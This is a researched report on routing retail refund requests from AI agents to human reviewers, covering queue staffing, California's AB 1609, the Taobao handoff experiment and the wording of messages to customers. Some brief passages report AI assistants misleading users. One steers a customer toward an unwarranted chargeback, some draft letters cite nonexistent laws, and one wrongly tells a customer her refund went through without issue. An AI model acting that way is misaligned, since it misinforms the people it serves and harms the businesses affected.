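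In theory, the threat of a delay could sort people as effectively as the delay itself. Eyal and Herlitz (2020), in *Symposium*, imagine telling a patient that she must wait six months for a specialist, then giving her an appointment immediately once she agrees to wait. By agreeing, she has already shown how much she values the appointment. They note that this fails if patients learn about it. It would be even less useful for refunds, because a liar can agree to wait for an $80 refund as easily as an honest customer can.

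### When software bears the hassle

Eyal and Herlitz also warn that an ordeal often falls on someone other than the person it was meant for. If a clinic is far away, an elderly patient's wife or daughter may have to drive him there. Customers can now pass some of the hassle of a refund to software. An AI assistant can write the claim and answer follow-up questions, and some phones can wait on hold and alert their owner when a person answers.

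For a single false claim, this changes the abuser's calculation only slightly. If software reduces the cost of his effort and waiting to zero, a claim becomes unprofitable when the chance of a handoff exceeds 88%, rather than 82%. He still faces the risk of refusal and the sanction, which provided most of the deterrence. The difference is much larger over sixty attempts. Waiting would have taken five hours of his own time, worth $100, but it costs him almost nothing if a program does it.

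AI assistants may also encourage claims that their users would not have made alone. The cruise passenger showed Claude her documents and a photo of the ring and described her conversations with the salespeople. According to Couch-Friedman, the way she framed her question led Claude to conclude that she was a victim of fraud, and it advised her to dispute the charge immediately. She repeated Claude's argument to her card company. She may well have believed it, so she is hard to classify as an abuser, but the jeweler faced a dispute over a ring that she had willingly bought and still had.

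Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, sees many complaints of this kind from travelers. They are well written and look researched, but some cite laws that don't exist, and nearly all end with inflated demands and a deadline. Companies often ignore them. A traveler with a real grievance can therefore lose her case because her assistant made it sound like a threat. A retailer that gets such a letter would do better to ignore the tone and check the order.

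An assistant could greatly help some honest customers. The disability applicants who lost their local office also lost people who knew how to complete the forms, and software might do some of that work for a customer who struggles with English or with long web pages. A retailer that blocks all assistants would take this help away. If it makes its forms longer to hinder the software, the customers who fill them in by hand will suffer most.

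The retailer can instead use requirements that don't depend on the customer's patience. A limit on attempts per order works just as well when a program makes the attempts. Requiring customers to return the item also still works, because somebody has to pack the broken headphones and send them back even if an assistant can write a flawless account of the fault in seconds.

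## Staffing the queue and meeting legal limits on waiting

A retailer can end up with a long queue without wanting anyone to wait. Waiting time depends mainly on how many requests the AI agent hands off and how many reviewers are on duty. When reviewers are busy almost all the time, a few extra handoffs can multiply the wait.

### Seven reviewers and the Erlang C formula

The invented retailer sends 450 flagged requests and 50 random audits to reviewers each day. That is an escalation rate of 5%, or 50 handoffs an hour. If seven reviewers are on duty and each takes six minutes on average to decide a case, they can decide 70 cases an hour. Some customers still wait, because requests arrive in clusters and some cases take much longer than six minutes.

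A. K. Erlang, an engineer at the Copenhagen telephone company, published a formula for such queues in 1917, and call centers still use it under the name Erlang C. Let *λ* be the number of handoffs arriving per hour, *μ* the number of cases one reviewer can decide per hour, and *N* the number of reviewers. The workload *A* = *λ*/*μ* is the number of reviewers the requests keep busy on average. The chance that a new request has to wait is

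*P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*), where

*X* = (*A*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*) and

*S* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1) / (*N*−1)!

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *X* measures how likely it is that all the reviewers are busy, and *S* how likely it is that at least one is free. The average wait in hours, counting people served at once as waiting zero, is

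*W* = *P* / (*Nμ* − *λ*).

For the retailer, *λ* = 50, *μ* = 10, *N* = 7 and *A* = 5. *X* is then 54.3 and *S* is 113.1, so 32% of requests wait. Dividing 0.32 by the spare capacity of 20 cases an hour gives an average wait of about one minute.

Now suppose that customers who want help from a person add up to 15 handoffs an hour.

| Escalation rate | Handoffs an hour | Average wait | Share waiting more than 15 minutes |
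| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50 | 1.0 minute | 0.2% |
| 5.5% | 55 | 1.8 minutes | 1% |
| 6% | 60 | 3.7 minutes | 5% |
| 6.5% | 65 | 9.5 minutes | 23% |
| 7% | 70 | Grows without limit | Grows toward 100% |

At 7%, requests arrive as fast as seven reviewers can decide them. The reviewers can't make up for time lost in quiet spells, so the queue tends to lengthen as long as requests keep arriving at that rate. At 8%, ten more people join the queue each hour than leave it, so about 100 would be waiting after ten hours.

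These are long-run averages. A queue close to capacity builds up slowly, so a retailer that starts each morning with an empty queue would see shorter waits than the lower rows show. But the formula also assumes that handoffs arrive at a steady rate. If the same 500 handoffs came at 40 an hour in the morning and 60 an hour in the afternoon, the average wait would be 2.3 minutes instead of one.

Adding one reviewer shortens waits considerably when the team is near capacity. At 65 handoffs an hour, an eighth reviewer cuts the average wait from 9.5 minutes to 1.9. At the $5 per six-minute case assumed earlier, that reviewer costs $500 a day and saves customers about 82 hours of waiting a day.

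Hurrying has a similar effect. If the seven reviewers spent five minutes on each case instead of six, the average wait at 65 handoffs an hour would fall to 1.4 minutes. But if hurrying lowered their catch rate from 70% to 60%, they would miss nine more of the 90 abusive requests that the risk score flags each day. That would cost the retailer $720 a day, more than the eighth reviewer would.

If the agent offered to transfer the customer to a person in 1,000 conversations a day, as in the earlier example, the total would reach 110 handoffs an hour. The retailer would need at least 12 reviewers to keep up, and 13 for an average wait of about a minute and a half. Hiring them may be worthwhile, but stopping unnecessary offers is cheaper.

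### What abandonment hides

Erlang C assumes that nobody gives up. If customers are instead willing to wait 15 minutes on average, with some much more patient than others, the average time in the queue at 65 handoffs an hour falls from 9.5 minutes to about 80 seconds. The average falls because 9% of the people in the queue, or 58 a day, leave without an answer, which shortens the wait for everyone behind them.

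At 80 handoffs an hour, the queue would grow without limit if nobody gave up. Because 18% of people do give up, the average wait is only 2.7 minutes, and a manager who looks only at waiting times could think the queue is working well. The evidence on hassle suggests that the people who leave aren't necessarily those with the weakest claims.

Fifteen minutes may also be longer than people are willing to wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But fewer than a quarter of all respondents would wait more than five minutes.

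### Floods, separate queues and callbacks

A surge in handoffs can come from a failed delivery route, a bad software update or people who provoke the agent until it passes them to a person. If pranksters account for the extra 15 handoffs an hour, everyone's average wait rises from one minute to nine and a half, though the pranksters have nothing important to lose by waiting.

Fraudsters, who cope with waiting better than ordinary users do, can make the queue longer by filing the same request several times. The retailer can prevent this by allowing only one open handoff per order.

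It can also put flagged requests and requests for help in separate queues. But dividing the reviewers into two fixed teams would work badly, because one team would sometimes be idle while customers waited for the other. If two of the seven reviewers handled the 15 requests for help an hour, those customers would wait almost eight minutes on average, and the other five reviewers could not keep up with the 50 flagged requests and audits.

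It is better for all seven reviewers to serve both queues and take requests for help first. Customers who ask for help then wait 52 seconds on average, while flagged requests and audits wait 12 minutes. The overall average is still 9.5 minutes, because changing the order of service doesn't add capacity.

The retailer can hold flagged customers' payouts instead of making them spend those 12 minutes in a chat window. If a fraudster asks for help to get into the faster queue, the retailer can move him back to the slower one if the risk score has already flagged his claim.

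A callback also spares people the wait and moves work from busy hours to quiet ones. Suppose reviewers can handle 70 cases an hour, and handoffs jump to 90 for one hour and then fall to 40. The reviewers end the busy hour 20 cases behind, then have room for 30 extra cases an hour, so they catch up in 40 minutes. But if handoffs stay above 70 an hour all day, the list of promised calls grows just as the queue would have.

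Callbacks also help with doubtful claims. Calling the number already on the account helps confirm the customer's identity, and customers may be less likely to lie when they have to explain their claim to a person. The retailer should offer a written alternative to people who can't easily use the phone.

### When no reviewer is free

The retailer needs to decide in advance what the AI agent does when every reviewer is busy. If the agent pays every waiting claim, fraudsters can flood the queue to get paid without review. If it refuses them all, honest customers lose money because the retailer is short of staff.

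One compromise is to use the single-request rule from earlier to review fewer refunds at busy times. A long wait raises *w*, the goodwill lost by delaying an honest customer. If *w* rises from $2 to $8, the chance of abuse that justifies reviewing an $80 refund rises from 16% to 24%. The retailer could then pay claims with a 16% to 24% chance of abuse without a review and hold those above 24% for a reviewer.

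Fraudsters may learn to file at busy times, so random audits should continue then, even if reviewers can't get to them until the evening. Reviewers should start with the held claims that put the most money at risk, rather than the oldest. Otherwise a backlog of $20 claims could keep them from reviewing a $700 claim before its hold expires and the retailer pays it automatically.

A customer who asks for a person may have a problem that the AI agent can't solve, so if nobody is free, the agent should offer her a specific time for a call. California law will soon require roughly that.

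### California's right to reach a person

AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* reproduces the chaptered text, which the governor signed on September 28. The act covers businesses with gross annual revenue above $500 million nationally and protects people whose account address is in California.

The invented retailer would almost certainly qualify. Its customers request $800,000 in refunds a day, or about $290 million a year. For its revenue to be below $500 million, they would have to request refunds on more than half of what they bought.

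During regular business hours, a covered business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. When a customer asks, it must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect her to a person within 15 minutes, or
- give her a specific appointment, within one business day, at which a person will call or connect with her.

Pharmacies under the state's patient-consultation rule can instead return a call within one business hour. Once a customer reaches a person, the business must try not to keep her on hold for more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total, including any queue for a second person. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business that has no phone line when the act takes effect doesn't have to open one, as long as customers can reach a person promptly another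 way.

The act also forbids a covered business from presenting a chatbot as a human, so the business cannot pass an AI agent off as an employee to make customers feel judged.

Under the chaptered text, the maximum fine is $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each subsequent one. CalMatters' *AB 1609* confirms these amounts. PYMNTS gives the maximum as $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's own summary gives $10,000.

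The text is unclear on whether each customer who waits too long counts as a separate violation. At 65 handoffs an hour, about 34 of the 150 customers a day who ask the retailer for help would wait more than 15 minutes. If each counted as a separate violation and all were Californians without an appointment, the maximum fine for the first day would be $335,000, while another reviewer would cost $500.

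A business has a strong defense if it made a good-faith effort, which means using "commercially reasonable and practicable" methods to comply. An occasional long wait on a busy afternoon is therefore unlikely to lead to a fine. The act also excuses failures caused by power cuts, telecommunications outages and other events outside the business's control.

Only a public prosecutor can enforce the act. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Doctorow (2026) criticizes this because customers can't sue and a company might win over or intimidate the prosecutor. He adds that customers who taped calls as evidence would risk breaking California's law on recording conversations.

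The act's exemptions are narrower than Doctorow says. He lists phone and internet companies, utilities, hospitals and credit reporting agencies. But the act exempts telecommunications and water services only if they comply with specified state service rules, and hospitals only when they communicate about health care or its administration, including billing. It has no general exemption for electricity companies.

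### The dispute over the 15-minute limit

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer service workers, sponsored the act. Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, argues in his office's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026) that customers lose hours to phone menus and chatbot loops when they need a prescription or have a billing problem. Frank Arce, a vice president of the union, adds that human support is more effective and better for privacy.

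The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites an Ipsos white paper in which 85% of respondents said they usually need a person to solve their problem, while 35% said chatbots solve problems effectively. These answers describe older systems, and current AI agents can do much more. The union acknowledges that it also wants to protect its members' jobs. But even a very capable agent will sometimes refuse a valid claim, and the customers it wrongly refuses still need recourse.

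Zbur first proposed a limit of five minutes. According to Industry Insider, lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour. The change from five minutes to 15 greatly affects staffing. With the retailer's seven reviewers and 60 handoffs an hour, 27% of people would wait more than five minutes, but only 5% would wait more than 15.

In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the five-minute version, arguing that rushed workers would make mistakes and expose customers to fraud (CalChamber, 2026). Its example was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The company has to verify the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and a short limit on hold times makes those checks harder.

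The final act largely allows for this example, because it limits how long the caller waits on hold but not how long the conversation lasts or how many days the company takes to verify his documents. Haste is still a reasonable worry in general, since a manager can meet the 15-minute limit by pushing reviewers to finish sooner. For the retailer, the abuse missed as a result would cost more than hiring another reviewer.

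The coalition opposed the 15-minute version too. In June, CalChamber (2026) objected that fixed limits would make it harder to prioritize calls by urgency or fraud risk. It also warned that businesses would have to staff for peak demand at all times unless callbacks and appointments counted as compliance. The final text counts appointments, but allows one business day instead of the 48 hours the coalition wanted. A business can therefore connect urgent callers immediately and give others a time the next day.

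Legislators also accepted the coalition's requests to determine residence by account address and to excuse outages. They did not accept its proposal to give customers a right to reach a person only when the chatbot had failed to address their concern. Under that rule, companies and customers could have disputed what counts as failure. For example, a chatbot that wrongly refuses a refund would still record the request as addressed.

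The libertarian think tank Reason Foundation makes a related argument against the five-minute draft in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026). It points out that companies use chatbots partly to cope with swings in demand, and that a strict limit would make them hire more people instead. It proposes judging companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, with either people or chatbots.

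A standard based on results would suit the retailer's honest customers, who want a refund more than a conversation. But it would be hard to enforce, because a company can count a refused claim as resolved, and a regulator would have to examine the claim to find out whether the refusal was right. Waiting time is a poorer measure of good service but much easier to verify.

The Reason Foundation also noted that the draft didn't require businesses to log or report how long customers wait. The final act doesn't either, so a prosecutor may have to rely on complaints. It also drops the draft's requirement that businesses have a process for handling complaints about unavailable staff. A retailer still has good reason to keep its own log, since it may need to prove that it made a good-faith effort.

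Internet Works, an industry group quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that companies would replace useful AI tools with static help pages. The final text gives them little reason to do so, because it requires companies to provide a person whether or not they use a chatbot. It also leaves out free services, another of the group's concerns. Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to covering services sold to other businesses, and the act exempts communication channels meant only for business customers.

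### Food deliveries and other American laws

California already has a similar rule for food delivery platforms. The governor approved AB 578 in October 2025 (California Legislature, *AB-578 Food delivery platforms*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026, according to Restaurant Dive. A platform may use an automated system first, but it must promptly connect the customer with a person if the system can't address her concern. Legilist's summary, *AB 578*, doesn't give a time limit in minutes.

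AB 578 also requires the platform to give a full refund if an order never arrives or is the wrong one, and the customer can choose to have the refund sent to her original method of payment. Exceptions include cases where the platform determines that the customer was responsible for the non-delivery. A platform that suspects a false claim therefore has to look for evidence and can't rely on the customer giving up.

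Uber and organized labor supported AB 578, while the technology trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)*. Uber's support suggests that at least one large platform considered the cost manageable.

Utah and Maine have passed laws on disclosing AI in consumer dealings, but disclosure doesn't give a customer access to a person. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, provided for appeals of adverse decisions about matters such as loans, jobs, housing and insurance, with human review where technically feasible. It didn't cover ordinary retail refunds, and the legislature later postponed it.

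The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis mentions a bill by two US senators that would require call centers to disclose whether an agent is an AI and to transfer customers to a US-based center on request. As of June 2026, the committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful.

### Spain and the European Union

Spain limits waiting times more strictly. Its customer service law, passed in December 2025, gave companies a year to adapt. It covers providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications, and large companies in other sectors. Customers can insist on speaking to a person, and companies must answer 95% of calls in less than three minutes on average. They must also generally resolve complaints within 15 working days, whereas AB 1609 sets no deadline for a decision.

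With 50 handoffs an hour, the invented retailer's seven reviewers would answer about 88% of customers within three minutes, and eight would answer 96%. Seven reviewers would easily meet California's limit, since almost nobody would wait 15 minutes.

European Union law gives customers no general right to a human customer service agent. The AI Act requires companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, including marketplaces, to offer a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, but a shop that sells only its own goods generally falls outside that rule. For financial services sold at a distance, a 2023 directive lets consumers ask for a person before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterward, if the company uses a chatbot or similar tool.

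### Human review of automated decisions

In some cases, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have somebody reconsider a decision, which is different from a right to talk to somebody. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

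Refusing an $80 refund may or may not be significant enough for the article to apply. Closing a customer's account or cancelling her contract because software suspects fraud is more likely to qualify. In 2023, the EU's highest court widened the article's reach by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same logic, having a worker click "refuse" whenever a fraud score is high might not avoid the rule.

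The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about these decisions and let them object, have a human intervene and contest the result.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that a new California law, SB 947, bars employers from relying on automated systems for disciplinary and termination decisions without human review. The law does not extend this protection to customers.

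### Slowing suspected abusers within the law

AB 1609's 15-minute limit applies when the customer asks for a person. The act has no provision for claims that the retailer itself sends to a reviewer, so flagged requests can apparently wait longer if the customer hasn't asked for a person. It also doesn't limit how long the AI agent may pause between repeated attempts to obtain the same discount.

If a suspected abuser asks for a person, the retailer has no special exemption. The April draft exempted cases where time pressure might increase fraud, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text omits that exemption. A retailer that deliberately kept suspects on hold for 40 minutes would find it hard to show a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes.

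The business can still offer customers an appointment. The act doesn't require it to give every customer the same choice, so a retailer could connect unflagged customers immediately and call flagged ones the next day, after it has had time to check the delivery record. Other laws still apply, including those against discrimination, and a risk score that sent one ethnic group to the slower option more often could cause legal trouble.

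The retailer can also connect the customer to a person promptly and hold the refund while it investigates, because AB 1609 sets no deadline for paying it. Other consumer laws or the retailer's own published policy may set one.

The act also allows the tactic that Dukes and Zhu criticized, a first tier of workers with little authority. It defines a customer service agent as a person who provides service or support, but does not require that the person be able to grant a refund. CalChamber had asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would qualify. A business could therefore connect everyone within 15 minutes to workers who can only repeat the AI agent's refusal, which would not help honest customers.

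## Carrying out the handoff

Reaching a person within 15 minutes does little for a customer if that person can't solve the problem or doesn't try. In the largest test of what happens after a handoff, Taobao, the main marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba, ran a randomized experiment with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, found that the results depended heavily on what triggered the handoff.

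### The Taobao experiment

The workers were freelancers who answered chats remotely, usually about three at a time. For two weeks they handled every chat themselves. Then, for 17 days, Alibaba gave an AI agent to 302 of them, chosen at random, while the other 345 carried on as before.

Alibaba let the agent handle only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. A worker supervised each of these chats and remained responsible for finishing it, while also answering ordinary chats himself. Two programs monitored the agent's conversations, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either program could pass the chat to the worker, and he could also step in on his own initiative. Once he took over, he finished the chat without the agent.

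Alibaba paid its workers per chat. It multiplied this pay by a quality bonus for ordinary chats, but not for chats suitable for the agent. In those chats, a worker who patiently helped angry customers earned no more per chat than one who brushed them off.

Chats suitable for the agent became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem rose by 2.3 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. To compare the kinds of handoff, the researchers paired each chat the agent had started with a similar one that a worker in the other group handled alone.

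| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 9% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in | 12% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| No handoff | 35% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

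The paper treats differences in log duration as percentage differences, which is accurate only when the differences are small. With an exact conversion, the frustrated chats took about 50% longer, and the chats without a handoff were about 48% shorter.

Workers could make up for the agent's technical limits if they had more time, but they did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. Customers also gave low ratings when the agent solved the problem alone, even though they came back no more often than customers who had dealt with a person. These chats were so common that they account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, so better handoffs could have recovered only part of it.

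### Why the frustrated chats went badly

The software usually detected frustration late in the chat. Average message counts suggest that these customers had about seven exchanges with the agent before a person took over, compared with about three when the problem was technical and between three and four when the worker stepped in.

Workers also seem to have put less effort into frustrated chats than technical ones. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages in frustrated chats and 10 in technical ones. They took the initiative, for example by following up without being asked, in 44% of frustrated chats and 57% of technical ones. They asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions in frustrated chats, but were just as sympathetic. A language model scored the transcripts, and its scores on these measures matched those of human annotators more than 90% of the time.

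In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu attributes the reduced effort to learned helplessness, with workers giving up sooner because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what workers believed. An angry customer may also say less, or may already have told the AI agent everything a worker would ask. The pay scheme gave workers little reason to persist with a difficult customer, but it was the same for every kind of handoff, so it can't explain the difference between them.

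Alibaba randomized the workers but not the kinds of handoff. The researchers matched chats on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the histories of the customer and the worker. But a chat entered the frustrated group only because the customer later became annoyed, while the customer in the chat it was matched with may have stayed calm. Some of the gap between the groups would therefore appear even if the handoff had done no harm. Workers may also have chosen to step into chats that looked easy to save. Early takeover probably helps, but a firm would have to randomize the timing to find out how much.

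The experiment measured service quality and didn't identify abuse. In refund cases, a fraudster whom a reviewer rightly refuses will leave a bad rating and try again, and both would count as failures here. The agent also dates from 2024. A current one would probably need to hand over fewer chats, but there is no obvious reason to think customers are now more patient with seven useless exchanges.

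### When to hand over

In one of the Taobao transcripts, a customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The agent asked whether the question was about a closed transaction, apologized, and then said the refund had gone through without any issue. The worker who took over found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the refund request and refunded the rest. The agent could have handed over as soon as it saw that the two amounts didn't match and it couldn't explain the difference.

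Tynan (2026), in *How to manage the AI-to-human handoff*, describes a team whose support assistant transfers a user after two failed attempts, or immediately if the question falls outside its knowledge. This is one team's practice and has not been shown to be the best rule, but it fits the Taobao results better than waiting until the user is angry. It also adds relatively little burden while the queue has room.

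The invented retailer can't rely on its reviewers to notice trouble, as some Taobao workers did. Its agent handles 1,000 requests an hour, so each of the seven reviewers would have to watch about 143 conversations an hour while also deciding cases. Software has to monitor the conversations instead, and it should react to early signs of trouble, such as a customer rephrasing the same question, before the customer becomes angry.

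A flagged refund needs a different rule, because the agent doesn't have to fail first. Once the customer has given her order number, described the fault and sent a photograph, the retailer can calculate the risk score. If the score is high enough, the agent should hand the case to a reviewer before discussing the outcome. If the agent says "that looks fine" and then calls in a reviewer, it will seem to be taking back a refund. If it argues with the customer first, she will already be angry when she reaches the reviewer.

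### What the reviewer needs to know

A reviewer who starts by asking for the order number makes the customer repeat herself and suggests that her last ten minutes with the agent didn't count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on the original request word for word, the progress so far, the reason for the handoff with supporting evidence, and the current state of the task. It also allows the agent to propose next steps, provided they are labeled as suggestions. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes passing on similar information, including the full conversation and a readable summary of what the agent was trying to do. For the $80 headphones, the reviewer's screen might show the following:

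| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Request in the customer's words | "The left side is dead. I'd like my money back." |
| Evidence | Delivery scan from last Tuesday, one photograph, two other refunds this month |
| Actions taken | Agent asked for the photograph. It has neither promised nor refused a refund. |
| Reason for the handoff | Risk score of 22%, mainly because of the two recent refunds |
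| Still unknown | Whether the headphones in the photograph come from this order |

The row about promises keeps the retailer from contradicting itself. The reviewer needs the reason for the handoff to know whether to fix a failed upload or examine a doubtful claim. Without it, he may question an honest customer who only needed technical help, or approve a suspicious claim because he assumes the agent got stuck. The row for what is still unknown gives him something specific to ask.

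Poor records also slow down the whole queue. If reviewers spent an extra minute per case finding out what the agent already knew, each case would take seven minutes instead of six, and the average wait at 50 handoffs an hour would rise from 1.0 minute to 3.4. A Freshworks manager quoted by Tynan suggests tracking how long staff take to resolve issues after a handoff, since long times may mean that staff lack context. Long times may also mean that reviewers are being careful, so the retailer should read some of the conversations before drawing conclusions.

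Even a complete record helps only if the reviewer understands it. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, note that Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce Agentforce can all pass a human worker the conversation or a summary of it, but that the products' documentation doesn't describe any check that the worker has understood it. They propose having the receiver explain the situation back and identify what remains unresolved.

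Hospitals use a similar step when doctors change shifts. According to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, the I-PASS method ends with the receiving doctor summarizing the case. When trainee doctors began using the method, medical errors fell by 23%, and preventable injuries and other adverse events fell by 30%. The summary can't explain all of this improvement, because the method has four other elements and was introduced as part of a wider implementation program. Handing off a refund request is also much simpler than handing off a patient.

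For a refund, a one-sentence summary is enough. The reviewer can open with "I see that the left side of your headphones has stopped working and that you've already sent us a photo. Is that right?" An honest customer learns that she won't have to explain the problem again, and she can correct any mistake. Someone with a false story has to confirm it to a live person, and that kind of contact discouraged lying in the Zurich experiments.

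### What to tell the customer

Customers dislike transfers even when they save time. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) had people choose between waiting in line for a server who was certain to solve their problem and immediately using one who might fail and send them to a line. The waits were real, and participants received a fixed payment when they finished. They chose the second option less often than they would have if they had wanted only to minimize their expected time. They avoided it even when nothing on the screen identified one server as a chatbot, partly because they disliked uncertain waits and partly because they disliked being transferred.

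Showing participants the average total wait for each option made them more willing to start with the chatbot. More people also chose a chatbot that told them when it couldn't handle a request than one that always gave an answer, right or wrong, but only when waits were short. Kagan and colleagues recommend giving customers faster access to a person after a chatbot fails them. The retailer should limit this to technical failures, because giving priority after every refusal would also give it to fraudsters.

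The wait estimate should describe what the customer is likely to experience. The retailer's average wait is one minute, but two-thirds of customers don't wait at all and the rest wait three minutes on average. "Usually under five minutes" would be true for about 94% of customers if they all join the same queue.

Wording matters most when the retailer suspects the customer. Suppose that the request for the headphones has a high risk score and the agent sends this message:

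> Our system has flagged your refund request as possible fraud. An investigator will examine your claim. We may close your account for false claims.

The agent could instead write:

> Thank you for the photo. A person reviews some refund requests before we decide, and yours is one of them. A colleague will join this chat, usually within five minutes, and may ask about the delivery. If you can't wait, you can choose a time for us to call or message you. You'll have our decision by 5 p.m. tomorrow.

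Both messages tell a dishonest customer that he will have to deal with a person. The first also tells an honest customer that the retailer thinks she may be a criminal, and it gives her no way to help settle the matter. The second gives her a time limit and a choice of a call or a message at a chosen time. It doesn't offer a decision by email alone, because people with something to hide would probably prefer that. It also leaves out the score, which would help repeat fraudsters, and doesn't falsely call the check random.

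Most people who received the accusation would be innocent, since 360 of the 450 customers flagged each day in the earlier example are honest. If the accusing message drives away 5% of these honest customers, and each loss costs the retailer $60, the amount assumed earlier for a false refusal, the retailer loses $1,080 a day. Each abuser who withdraws a claim at this stage saves the retailer $5 of a reviewer's time and only $24 in expected payouts, because reviewers would have caught 70% of such claims anyway. To break even, the accusation would have to scare off at least 38 of the day's 90 flagged abusers, in addition to those the neutral message would deter.

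The 5% is an assumption, and direct evidence on accused shoppers is scarce. WTOP's *Should Banks Hunt Down Fraudsters?* (2025) reports research finding that bank customers who had lost money to fraud were much more likely to leave if the bank blamed them. Nobody suspected these victims of making false claims, so the comparison is loose, though an honest customer with broken headphones might well feel something similar. The benefit of threatening people is also doubtful, since warning them about audits did not significantly narrow the gap between chatbot and employee in Espartel and colleagues' experiment.

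If the customer asks why the retailer picked her request, the reviewer can name the fact that needs explaining: "The carrier recorded the parcel as delivered to your door, so I'd like to check what happened." Unlike a score of 22%, this is something she can answer, perhaps by mentioning a neighbor who takes in parcels.

### Does a refusal from a machine count for less?

The consulting firm Bain claims in *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* (2025) that customers find a refusal from a machine less legitimate than the same refusal from a person. If two bank employees refuse to refund a fee, the customer will grumble and move on, but if a bot refuses, the customer will insist on a person, "if only to have someone to argue with." Bain therefore advises companies to send complex or high-stakes problems to people immediately.

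Bain supports this with customer scores for digital service at US banks and telecommunications companies. The scores average between 40 and 50 for simple matters and sometimes fall below zero for complex ones. They show that complicated problems go badly online, but they don't compare a bot's refusal with a person's.

Experiments comparing chatbots with human representatives mostly contradict the claim about legitimacy. *The rise of chatbots* (2022) reports six studies of rejected service requests, in which people judged the service less harshly when a chatbot had turned them down, because they expect little flexibility from a machine. In one, described in CUHK Business School's *AI vs. humans*, 200 Chinese students received gift vouchers and could ask a chatbot or a human representative for a different gift. Everyone ended up with the default gift, but those who had dealt with the chatbot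 minded less.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found something similar with prices. When an offer was worse than people expected, they were more willing to buy if it came from an AI agent, because they didn't suspect a machine of being greedy. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues used ten studies of decisions such as whether to accept a loan or membership application. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, reports that people who were rejected thought roughly equally badly of the company whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision. Most managers they surveyed had expected people to react worse to the algorithm, as Bain does.

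But these experiments mainly measured what people thought of the company or whether they would accept its offer. Bain also makes a claim about what customers do next, which could still be right. If customers believe that a machine only follows rules while a person can bend them, they may resent the machine less and still appeal to a person. The retailer should therefore expect appeals and not treat each one as a sign that its agent handled the refusal badly.

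The agent can at least explain a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research by Wester and colleagues in which users found a language model's brief denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or redirected them. Inside Retail's *Retailers tough return policies spark customer backlash* describes experiments in which shoppers objected to stricter return policies unless the retailer gave a reason. "We can't refund this because the 30-day period ended on May 3, but the manufacturer's warranty still covers the fault" is better than "Your request does not meet our policy." The agent should leave out emotional apologies. *The rise of chatbots*, by Yu, Xiong and Shen, reports that the chatbot's advantage disappeared when its apology conveyed emotion, and that people found such apologies less sincere from a chatbot than from a person.

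Garvey and colleagues ask whether companies should use AI to get past people's resistance to a bad offer. A retailer would be doing this if it let its AI agent deliver unfair refusals because customers put up with them. Using an AI agent to deliver refusals is easier to defend when the refusals are correct and customers can easily appeal them.

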